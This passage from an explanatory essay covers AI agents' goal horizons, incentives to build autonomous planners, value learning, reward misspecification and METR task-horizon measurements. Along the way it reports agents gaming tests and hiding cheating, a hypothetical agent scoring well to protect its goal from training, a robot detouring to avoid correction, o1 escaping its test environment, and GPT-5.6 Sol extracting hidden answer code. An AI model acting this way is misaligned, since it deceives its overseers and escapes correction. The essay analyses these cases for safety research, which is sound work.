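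Barak and Edelman also gave a technical reason. If a system in training receives a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a chance *d* of leading to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *d*)ᴴ. If *d* is 1 percent, that chance is about 37 percent for 100 steps but about 0.004 percent for 1,000, so the system almost never gets a reward to learn from. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position, but nobody can rerun a company's last ten years. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding intermediate progress or by starting from a system that already makes few mistakes, and software is almost as easy to reset as chess. The argument is therefore better at explaining why AI would learn to program before it learned to run a company than at establishing a fixed limit on long tasks.

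A system that can plan far ahead may also still lack long-range goals. Barak and Edelman argued that a system trained on short-term rewards has no reason to develop such goals unless they help it earn the rewards. They used GPT-3 as an example. Text that repeats "blah" becomes very easy to predict after about ten repetitions, so a model with the goal of maximizing its total score over a long text would accept a few bad scores at the start and then write "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately and used text written by people.

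Today's coding agents are trained differently. Developers often score them on a whole task, which gives them a reason to accept an early setback if it improves the final result. But if an agent's score never depends on anything after the task ends, it has no obvious reason to take later events into account.

### How long-range goals could appear without anyone wanting them

That limit could fail in at least two ways.

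In the first, a hypothetical company trains a coding agent to produce software with few error reports in its first hour of use. The agent can do this by writing better code or by writing code that suppresses the reports. A month later, customers complain, and the company discovers the cheating and trains the agent not to repeat it. An agent that has stopped cheating will pass this training, but so will one that cheats only in ways that stay hidden for more than a month. Each time the company corrects a fault it discovered late, it may therefore favour agents that look further ahead.

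The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the agent to explain its decisions, and never reward the agent for measured results. But running software is such a good way to find out whether it works that a company which gave this up in training could well fall behind its rivals. This is the dispute's clearest link between commercial pressure and long goal horizons, and it depends on the cheating being very well hidden, because suppressed error reports eventually drive customers away and most firms try to avoid that. A company might still settle for training away each visible case, since that would be quicker than finding the cause.

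The other way needs no correction after the fact. If an agent somehow acquires a long-range goal during training and understands that low scores would lead the training process to change that goal, it has a reason to score well, whatever the goal is. Omohundro's chess robot protected its utility function for the same reason. Many long-range goals would produce the same good behaviour, so developers could not tell from the scores whether the agent had one. This story is speculative. It assumes that the agent has something like a single goal, when it may have a large collection of habits, and it does not explain where the goal came from. Barak and Edelman allowed that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-range goals, but they expected avoiding this to be easier than aligning an AI that people had deliberately built to care about the long term.

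### Carlsmith's estimate of the incentives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) tried to quantify the pressure. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks the third property because its model covers only the Go board.

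Carlsmith first gave reasons why developers might not build such systems. Many jobs, such as translation, do not seem to require planning. Specialized systems may be more efficient than general ones, and developers might avoid planning systems because of their dangers. He then gave three reasons to expect developers to build them anyway.

Planning is useful because many valuable jobs involve choosing steps based on their consequences. An AI running a research project needs to notice that an experiment has failed and decide what to do next. Available techniques may also favour planners, even if another design could do the same work in principle. Developers of language models, for example, found it easier to train one general model than to build a separate system for every job. Planning may also be a by-product of training a system to do something difficult, even if nobody asked for it.

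*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the idea of a by-product further, claiming that AI systems tend to become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The incident is good evidence that a model can get around an obstacle its developers did not expect it to tackle. But o1 was pursuing its assigned task, and nothing in the episode suggests it had an aim that would have outlasted the test.

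Carlsmith gave a probability of about 65 percent that his planning systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. If they did, he put the probability of strong incentives to build and deploy them at 80 percent, which made the probability of both 52 percent. He called his estimates rough and unstable. His definition does not require a system's objectives to be long-term, so an agent that planned well for one afternoon and then stopped could satisfy it. The 80 percent is therefore not an estimate of how likely competition is to produce agents with long-term goals.

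### What staying with tools would cost

The research organization RAND has estimated how much an economy might lose by keeping to tools. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", in which AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", in which it can also replace them. In Tool World, output is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*AL*)¹⁻ᵅ,

where *K* is physical capital, *A* the level of technology, *L* the number of human workers and *α* the share of output that goes to capital. AI can raise output only by helping researchers improve *A*. In Agent World, *L* becomes *L* + *ωN*, where *N* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is how many human workers each one is worth. Sytsma lets *ω* range from 1 to 10. The number of agents grows with investment in computing hardware, whose price falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 level. From some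 date between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also start to grow faster than the stock of hardware.

Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 many times, with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large. Tool World did better in only about 2 percent of runs. Sytsma calls this unsurprising, since the model ties Tool World, but not Agent World, to the growth of the human population.

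Extreme runs raised the averages considerably, and in some of them Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. The median advantage was 2.6 points a year, which compounds over 20 years to an economy about 1.7 times as large. That is still a very large difference, but less than half of the headline figure.

Sytsma also calculates that staying with tools through 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. If a disaster would cost the equivalent of 20 years of present output, for example, avoiding a 6 to 14 percent chance of it would be worth that much. On these grounds, choosing tools would be reasonable for someone who thinks agents carry a risk of that size, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent. The comparison also favours Agent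 World, because Sytsma assumes that safety and control are already solved and that the transition causes no disruption.

No company faces this choice, because a firm that gives up agents falls behind while most of the added safety goes to everyone else. Sytsma estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that reaching Agent World one year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Any firm or country that expected to capture even a small part of that would have a strong reason to hurry.

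The model is less informative about human approval than its names suggest. The two worlds differ in whether AI can do a worker's whole job and multiply, and neither represents an economy in which AI does most of the work but people approve the important steps. Such an economy might keep much of Agent World's growth or very little, depending on how many approvals it required. Sytsma's figures therefore estimate the growth lost by giving up machine labour altogether, which could be far more than the growth lost by supervising it.

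### What the rise of language-model agents has settled

Language models have provided evidence for both sides. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could work as a tool, because the models behind the first popular chatbots mostly answered questions and had no evident goal beyond the conversation. He was also right that programmers could separate calculation from execution, but this separation made execution easy to add. Within months of ChatGPT's release, hobbyists were connecting language models to programs that carried out the models' suggestions and returned the results. Developers later trained models specifically for this kind of work. Coding agents became more autonomous in a way much closer to the gradual removal of review steps that Karnofsky had proposed for data collection than to the reckless launch he feared.

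Gwern's economic argument has held up well in programming, where customers now pay for agents that carry out the work. But tools have not lost everywhere, and people still use chatbots for advice on a vast scale. His argument about learning has a more mixed record. He wrote that a tool trained on a fixed dataset "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", yet training on fixed text took language models further than that suggests. Practice on tasks whose results can be checked then made them much better at programming and mathematics, as his AlphaGo example would suggest.

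AI engineers have arrived well before AI chief executives, as Barak and Edelman predicted, but this does not show that their reason was correct. AI took up programming early partly because tests can score a program within minutes, which would be true even if intelligence turned out to help a great deal with long-range planning.

It is still unclear whether skill at long tasks gives agents long-range goals. An agent has to keep its aim until a task is done, but if it does a month of human work in three hours, the aim needs to last only three hours. The ability to do longer tasks is therefore weak evidence of longer-range goals, unless the work itself takes months, as running a shop would. In that case, the owner has deliberately given the agent a long-range goal.

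One of Barak and Edelman's examples could be used to test for goals that nobody assigned. They imagined a programming system that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could insert a faulty test now, accept a low score for doing so, and then get easy high scores on later tasks. They predicted that a system trained to do well on each task separately would not make this trade. If an agent repeatedly made it without being told to consider later tasks, that would be evidence that its goals extend beyond the current task. Never making the trade would be weaker evidence that they don't, since the agent might have recognized the test.

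## From 2015: what an unattended agent must learn about what people want

An agent that works for hours without being checked has to fill gaps in its instructions, even if it never develops long-range goals of its own. In 2015 Paul Christiano considered how much such an agent would have to learn about its user to fill those gaps well. He concluded that a modest kind of value learning would achieve more than many AI safety researchers assumed.

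### How far narrow value learning goes

In Christiano's Arbital article, a narrow value learner might learn that its user is trying to schedule an appointment. An ambitious one learns enough to keep pursuing the user's goals if the user dies tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilization people would want.

Watching the user more closely would not be enough for ambitious value learning because, as *What is narrow value learning?* points out, people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations nobody has faced. *What is ambitious value learning?* sets the practical obstacles aside by assuming unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to give a person false memories and put them in a simulated world to see what they do. A real agent might have to act before it had finished learning, and in conditions unlike the ones it learned from.

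Imitation is the simplest form of narrow value learning. An agent that copies how a company's bookkeepers handle invoices learns something about what the company wants, but it has nothing to copy when a customer offers to pay in a currency the company has never accepted.

Christiano acknowledged that this looks inadequate for a machine that plans much better than people over the long term. But he argued that people have clear instrumental aims, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems. An agent could learn these aims and use all its ability to pursue them without knowing what its user would eventually do with the resources. Such an agent would not necessarily lose out to rivals, which matters if competition decides what developers build.

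Christiano also thought an agent could help people with hard questions about values without knowing the answers. While they thought a question through, it could catch mistakes they would recognize as mistakes, such as a forgotten fact or a contradiction. Their conclusions after long, error-corrected deliberation could then serve as a definition of what they value. He used the term bootstrapping for the idea that people with AI assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with one short-term goal after another may be all they need.

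All of these arguments require a person to remain in control, do the deliberating or choose the next goal. They are therefore weakest for the buyers described in earlier sections, who want an agent because it saves them the attention this takes.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised a different difficulty in the comments beneath the post. An agent might learn a list of how much people value each material per gram in the circumstances it has seen. This would be easy to learn but would fail in new circumstances. Or it might learn the general idea of a resource and work out what counts as one as conditions change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had reposted the article in a series on value learning, said he meant something closer to the general idea. Wei Dai doubted that an agent could weigh one resource against another in a new situation without a rough idea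 of what people would use them for. He argued that people infer each other's immediate aims fairly well because they already know roughly what other people ultimately care about.

Shah conceded much of this. He expected the agent to know, for example, that people do not want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering. It would use this knowledge to interpret narrower wishes, but could not turn it into a function to maximize. Wei Dai compared such an agent to a human assistant who understands the boss's deeper values without trying to maximize them. He suggested that Shah was hoping for an algorithm for "corrigibility", a disposition to accept correction. Shah thought this was probably most of what he was hoping for.

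Language models have since made Shah's picture more plausible. The text they learn from contains much information about what people care about, so a billing agent can infer that a company needs its tax records without studying its user for months, though it may still fail to apply that information.

Shah said that narrow value learning needs feedback. If an agent acts autonomously for a very long time (he suggested thinking of centuries), people's instrumental goals will change, and something has to keep the agent on track. He compared ambitious value learning to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car. A car with sensors only has to notice small errors and correct them. A narrow value learner gets much of the information it needs to correct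 its errors from people's answers to its questions.

Narrow value learning may be enough even for a long task, such as a four-day software job, provided that the user's aims stay the same throughout and the agent can tell which choices its instructions leave open. Longer unattended runs therefore mostly increase the need for good *narrow* value learning. Ambitious value learning becomes necessary if nobody can correct the agent for so long that people's aims change, or if the agent is pursuing outcomes too distant for anyone to judge yet.

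### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total from a given reward function, which scores each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to find a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

Because people make mistakes, the learner needs a model of how their behaviour depends on what they want. The standard one is

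P(*a*|*s*) ∝ exp(*β*·*Q*(*s*,*a*)).

This is the probability that a person in situation *s* takes action *a*. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and choosing well from then on, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random if *β* is 0 and almost always makes the best choice if it is very large.

Suppose the billing agent from the first section thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its user cares about keeping old records. It then finds that the user made a backup before an earlier job. If the user cares, making a backup is worth 3 more than not making one. If the user does not care, it is worth 1 less because it takes time. With *β* = 1, a user who cares would make the backup about 95 percent of the time, and one who does not would make it about 27 percent of the time. The agent should therefore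 raise its estimate that the user cares from 50 to 78 percent, and a second backup would raise it to about 93 percent. But if the agent assumes a much more erratic user, with *β* = 0.1, the first backup should raise the estimate only to 55 percent.

Only the product of *β* and *Q* affects the formula's result, so doubling *Q* and halving *β* leaves the predictions the same. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. Reversing the sign of both also changes nothing, so a person who reliably chose what they liked least would look like someone with the opposite tastes who chose well. The learner therefore has to assume something about people's competence before it can learn what they want.

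Shah worked on this problem, and in an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, he gave the example of hyperbolic discounting, a bias that makes people care less about the future than they could rationally defend. A manager who keeps putting off invoices until the late fees arrive does not want to pay late fees, but an agent that assumed the manager was a rational planner might conclude that he did and pay every bill a week late. Shah wanted the learner to learn people's biases instead of having programmers assume them. But the calculation above suggests that it would still need some starting assumption, for example that people usually do better than chance.

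A similar model can cover other kinds of evidence. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli treats many forms of human input as approximately rational choices from a set of options, even if nobody listed those options. For instance, a user who interrupts a coding agent has chosen not to let it continue, and the agent can learn from that choice.

### Learning from comparisons

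In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and a program learns a reward function from their choices. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method emerged for domains where designing a reward function directly is hard. For example, few people could write a formula for a good summary, but most can say which of two they prefer.

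Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the usual model. If *R*(*h*) is the total reward for a piece of behaviour *h*, a person prefers *h* to an alternative *h′* with probability

*σ*(*R*(*h*) − *R*(*h′*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is the earlier choice model with two options and *β* = 1. If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either. If *h*'s total is higher by 2, the person chooses it about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well on that function.

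The method rewards whatever people judge to be good, even when they are wrong. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an attempt to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. They expect such errors to become harder to spot as AI systems produce more complex work.

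Comparing long runs is slow as well as unreliable. To compare two four-day attempts at moving a billing program, a reviewer would have to read both. Van Roy describes ways for AI systems to do part of this work. One system could choose the better attempt and give a short reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree, or two systems could debate which attempt was better. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down principles and an AI system judges how well the behaviour follows them.

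Today's developers combine these methods. They train language models on examples of good answers and on comparisons of answers made by people and other AI models, often guided by written principles. For programming and mathematics, they also reward a model when its program passes the tests or its answer is correct. That reward makes an agent more skilful but teaches it little about whether its user wanted the old records deleted. Developers rarely fit an explicit reward function to an individual user. Once in use, an agent mostly infers what its user wants from the request, the earlier conversation, the files and any standing instructions.

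### Rewarding the means instead of the end

People often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that understood her reason would look for a healthier ice cream, while one that assumed she liked vegetables would cook more of them.

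Marklund and colleagues studied how much harm this confusion can do, using an agent that moves among three states. It spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 per step, and then a goal with a large reward *M*, after which it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability *ε*. The best policy is to keep heading for the goal. A longer version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives this policy's average reward per step as *ε*(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2*ε*). If *ε* is 0.01 and *M* is 1,000, that is about 9.8.

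Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the agent 50 per step on the stepping stone. Under this function, staying there earns 50 per step, while continuing to head for the goal earns only about 10.3, because the agent spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will therefore stay on the stepping stone forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 9.9 on the stepping stone has the same effect, and 9.9 is less than 1 percent of the reward at the goal.

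The main theorem generalizes this. Let *r* be the true reward and *V* the value of a state, meaning the extra reward that a person can expect to follow from being there. A learned reward function confuses the two if, apart from changes of scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − *w*)·*r* + *w*·*V*,

where *w* is above 0. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however small the minimum *w*, an agent that maximizes such a function will get the worst possible result if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. In the numerical example, a *w* of 1.2 percent is enough.

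They also showed how this error can arise from ordinary comparisons. Suppose people judge a piece of behaviour by the reward along the way plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learner assumes they judge only by the reward along the way. If people compare enough single steps to cover all the states, the learned reward function will match *V* completely. In the three-state example, the agent will then get stuck even if *M* is only slightly above 1.

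Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment, agents trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded them for getting closer to the key. Programmers have made the same mistake in reward functions written by hand. One group rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a destination, and it learned to circle the destination forever. A known remedy is to reward progress and subtract the same amount for lost ground, so that going in circles produces no net reward.

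Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often start treatment by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. A system that learned from therapists' choices might assign reward to the one-minute exercise itself. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system could then get more reward by repeating the exercise indefinitely than by curing anyone. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a responsible company would notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck on some other intermediate step.

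The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think its definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. It also applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, and so has a very long goal horizon. A known deadline would change the result. If the job ended after 100 steps, the agent with the faulty reward of 50 would stay on the stepping stone until the last moment and then move to the goal, because the goal gives far more reward than one more step of waiting. The result is therefore more worrying for an agent that runs a service indefinitely than for one that does a single job and stops.

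An agent can make this error even when its reward function is correct. Ngo and colleagues describe agents that earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use, because the reward function had never given them a reason to distinguish collecting keys from opening boxes.

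### Agents that stay unsure

In the story of King Midas, a genie grants the king's wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and the king ruins his food and loses his daughter. Van Roy notes that the story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what the king wanted and had asked whether the wish included food.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put this idea into a mathematical model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities for what the function might be and updates them as it watches the person. Both players gain when the robot learns, so the person has a reason to teach it, perhaps by demonstrating something in an instructive way instead of the quickest way, and the robot has a reason to watch, wait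 or ask. The model assumes that the person knows what they want, which Christiano and Shah doubted for questions about the distant future.

Inverse reinforcement learning alone does not make an agent ask questions. In an example from another Arbital article, a robot assigns a 60 percent chance to its user wanting a delivery at home and a 40 percent chance to the office. It always acts on the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, so it values home delivery at 1 and office delivery at 0. One route home passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user saw the robot and redirected it to the office, its reward under its current function would fall from 1 to 0. The robot would therefore take a detour to avoid the user, even if the detour lowered its reward by up to 0.4. A robot that kept both possibilities open would expect 0.6 from going straight home and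 1 from meeting the user first, so it would accept a detour of the same length to find the user.

The article describes two solutions. The robot could learn what people think of its methods as well as its results, since nearly anyone would object to a robot that avoided them to escape correction. Alternatively, designers could base its reward on everything it will have learned by the end, including answers it has not heard yet. The robot would then treat the user's wishes as a fact to discover and would have the right reason to look for evidence. The second solution is more elegant but harder to apply to a system that cannot do the full calculation. The article does not present the problem as a serious obstacle to value learning.

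### What a question is worth

An agent that is willing to ask still has to decide when a question is worth the delay. Suppose the billing agent has copied the old records and is about to delete the originals. Deletion is worth 10 if the user wants it, which is 90 percent likely, and −50 if the user still needs the originals, which is 10 percent likely. Deleting without asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the agent asks first, it deletes the records only when the user agrees and otherwise leaves them alone, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, minus the value lost to the delay, so asking is better if that loss is less than 5.

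With better value learning, the agent can recognize more bad cases in advance from evidence it already has, such as the user's past backups. The table shows the results as the remaining chance of a bad case falls.

| Chance that deletion is a mistake | Act at once | Ask first, before the cost of delay | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 5% | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |

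The gain from asking is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, regardless of how valuable the action is when it goes well.

If the penalty for delay is 6, an agent with a 10 percent chance of error should act at once, because asking is worth only 3. The user then loses needed records one time in ten. Better value learning can cut that to one time in a hundred without any delay. Under pressure to act quickly, the agent therefore has to rely on what it has learned about the user's values instead of asking.

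But better value learning can also lead to more mistakes. If the delay reduces the benefit to the user by 2, the agent with a 10 percent chance of error should ask every time, so it never deletes records that the user needs. The agent with a 1 percent chance should not ask, so it sometimes deletes them. The user is still better off on average, with 9.4 instead of 7, but now faces a rare large loss instead of a small regular one. That may be worse for society if much of the large loss falls on someone who had no say in it, such as a customer whose payment history disappears.

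There is often an easier remedy. If a backup cuts the loss caused by a mistaken deletion from 50 to 2, acting at once is worth 8.8 even with a 10 percent chance of error. The backup achieves nearly as much as the improvement in value learning. Actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing every customer, have no such remedy.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows its own chance of error. If it believes the chance is 1 percent when it is 10 percent, and a delay reduces the value of the result by 2, it will act without asking and do 3 worse on average than if it had asked. The agent also has to notice when there is something to ask about. People's answers can be wrong too. If a hurried user approves one in five of the deletions they will later regret, asking is worth 8 instead of 9.

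### Why length matters

The first section used an error rate of 0.1 percent per action. If errors are independent, an agent with that rate has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 actions without a misjudgement, but only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000. An agent that runs ten times as long therefore needs value learning about ten times as reliable to finish the same share of its jobs without a misjudgement.

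The answer depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. An agent might misread one job in a thousand from the start and get every action in that job wrong, but make no mistakes in its other jobs. Its average error rate would also be 0.1 percent per action, yet it would complete 99.9 percent of its 1,000-action jobs without a misjudgement. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, misreading some jobs entirely and making scattered mistakes in others.

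The number of actions is also a crude measure of how often an agent could misjudge its user. Most steps in a software job, such as opening a file or rerunning a test, raise no question about what the user wants. If only 20 of the 1,000 actions raise one, and the agent has a 0.1 percent chance of misjudging each, its chance of finishing the job without an error is 98 percent. The agent may also catch some of its mistakes before they do harm. If it catches half of them in the original example, its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from 37 to 61 percent.

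The problem is worse when errors are not independent in other ways. The error rate may rise during a run as the agent gets further from the situations its instructions were written for, or as one wrong decision leads to others. Many customers may also use copies of the same model. If the model is wrong about what companies do with old records, all the copies may make the same mistake in the same week, although each customer sees only its own.

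The pattern of errors also affects when people should check. If errors are scattered, a check catches only those made so far, so a long run needs checks throughout. If most errors come from misreading the job, one question at the start could prevent nearly all of them, and the agent could then work unattended for days. That question takes a few minutes however long the run is, so even a buyer in a hurry has little reason to skip it.

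## From 2023: what commercial customers pay for

Programmers were the first large group of customers to pay for agents that work alone for more than a few minutes. They began in earnest in 2025, two years after hobbyists tried to build general-purpose agents out of chatbots.

### From chatbots to agents that work for hours

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, the best known of the early attempts, in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out and reported the result back to the model. It waited for the user's approval before each command unless the user turned on "continuous mode". Auto-GPT attracted huge interest, but it often got stuck repeating the same steps, and few people found work that it could do reliably.

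Tests from the same year gave similar results. WebArena tested agents on 812 tasks on copies of ordinary websites, such as an online shop. The best agent built on GPT-4 completed about 14 percent of them, while people completed about 78 percent. SWE-bench measured whether models could fix 2,294 real bugs in open-source software, and the best model fixed about 2 percent.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. If an agent has a small error rate *e* per step and cannot recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 0.69/*e* steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job it can finish with the same chance of success. Learning to notice and repair mistakes also lets an agent finish longer jobs.

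By the end of 2024, models had become reliable enough for commercial agents. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use Google's Deep Research as their standard example. It searches the web, assesses what it finds and writes a report without asking anyone to approve each step. Hadfield and Koh list OpenAI's first agents as Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, and Codex, a programming agent released that May. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Programming suited agents because customers can test the code and a mistake usually harms nobody until someone uses the code.

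### Why developers train on long tasks

A language model first learns by predicting text, and most published text is finished work. A program on a public website seldom comes with the failed versions that preceded it. Text prediction therefore teaches a model a lot about what good programs look like and much less about what to do when a program crashes. Reinforcement learning teaches the second skill by having the model do the job itself, for example by repairing a copy of faulty software and running it to see what still fails.

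The Chinese company DeepSeek published one version of the method in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing. If the model completes a task half the time, eight attempts have a 99 percent chance of including both successes and failures. The chance is only about 8 percent if it completes the task 1 percent or 99 percent of the time.

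As models improve, short tasks stop teaching them anything, so developers have to find harder ones, and longer tasks are an obvious source. Developers would therefore have a reason to train models on long tasks even if no customer had asked for them. The expense discourages this, since a task that takes three hours may yield a single score at the end.

Customers have more influence over which long tasks developers choose. In 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces for training agents, including copies of common business software. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to follow the templates professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. OpenAI also tests its models on projects from consulting, finance and design.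 In one legal test it reports, any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, which is roughly how a law firm would judge it.

However, developers can train only on tasks they can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has worked best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Training therefore concentrates on work that customers will pay for and that is easy to check.

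### How long a task agents can finish

To calculate the task horizons described in the first section, METR times professionals with an average of about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent task horizon, and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

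The table shows results for some of the leading models. The first five rows come from the revised estimates METR (2026) published in January, and the range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% task horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
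| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. The lengths of its long tasks were also uncertain. In the January version, 31 tasks were supposed to take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

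The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the year the trend starts. METR's January estimates give a doubling time of 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A year of growth at those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which steepened the trend between them although the models had not changed.

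*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's estimates with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase a year. Results were much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

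### What 50 percent leaves out

Few customers would accept a 50 percent failure rate, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 289 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. The figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, were 173 and 32 minutes. The newer model's 50 percent horizon was two-thirds longer and its 80 percent horizon slightly shorter, but both differences were well within the uncertainty.

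If an agent failed at a constant rate per step, its 50 percent horizon would be only about 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly 11. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks were in the successful third could let the agent do them unsupervised, even though the agent's average success rate looked unacceptable.

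A firm that cannot tell them apart is in a much worse position. METR warns that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more (see section one). Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two figures gives a 98 percent horizon of about 22 seconds. This is a long extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. But it shows how an agent can have a task horizon of nearly five hours and still be unfit to work without checks.

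Cheating makes the measurements harder to interpret. In June METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs. A customer who noticed the cheating and wanted the job done properly would count those runs as failures.

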